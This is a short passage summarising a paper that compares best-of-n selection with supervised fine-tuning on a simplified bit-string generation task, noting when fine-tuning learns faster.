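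Imitation can still be the better choice. Seamus, Raman and colleagues compare best-of-n with supervised fine-tuning on a simplified task of generating bit strings in *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*. If the models being trained can represent the target exactly, fine-tuning learns faster as responses get longer. If they can't, the better method depends on how the assumption fails.
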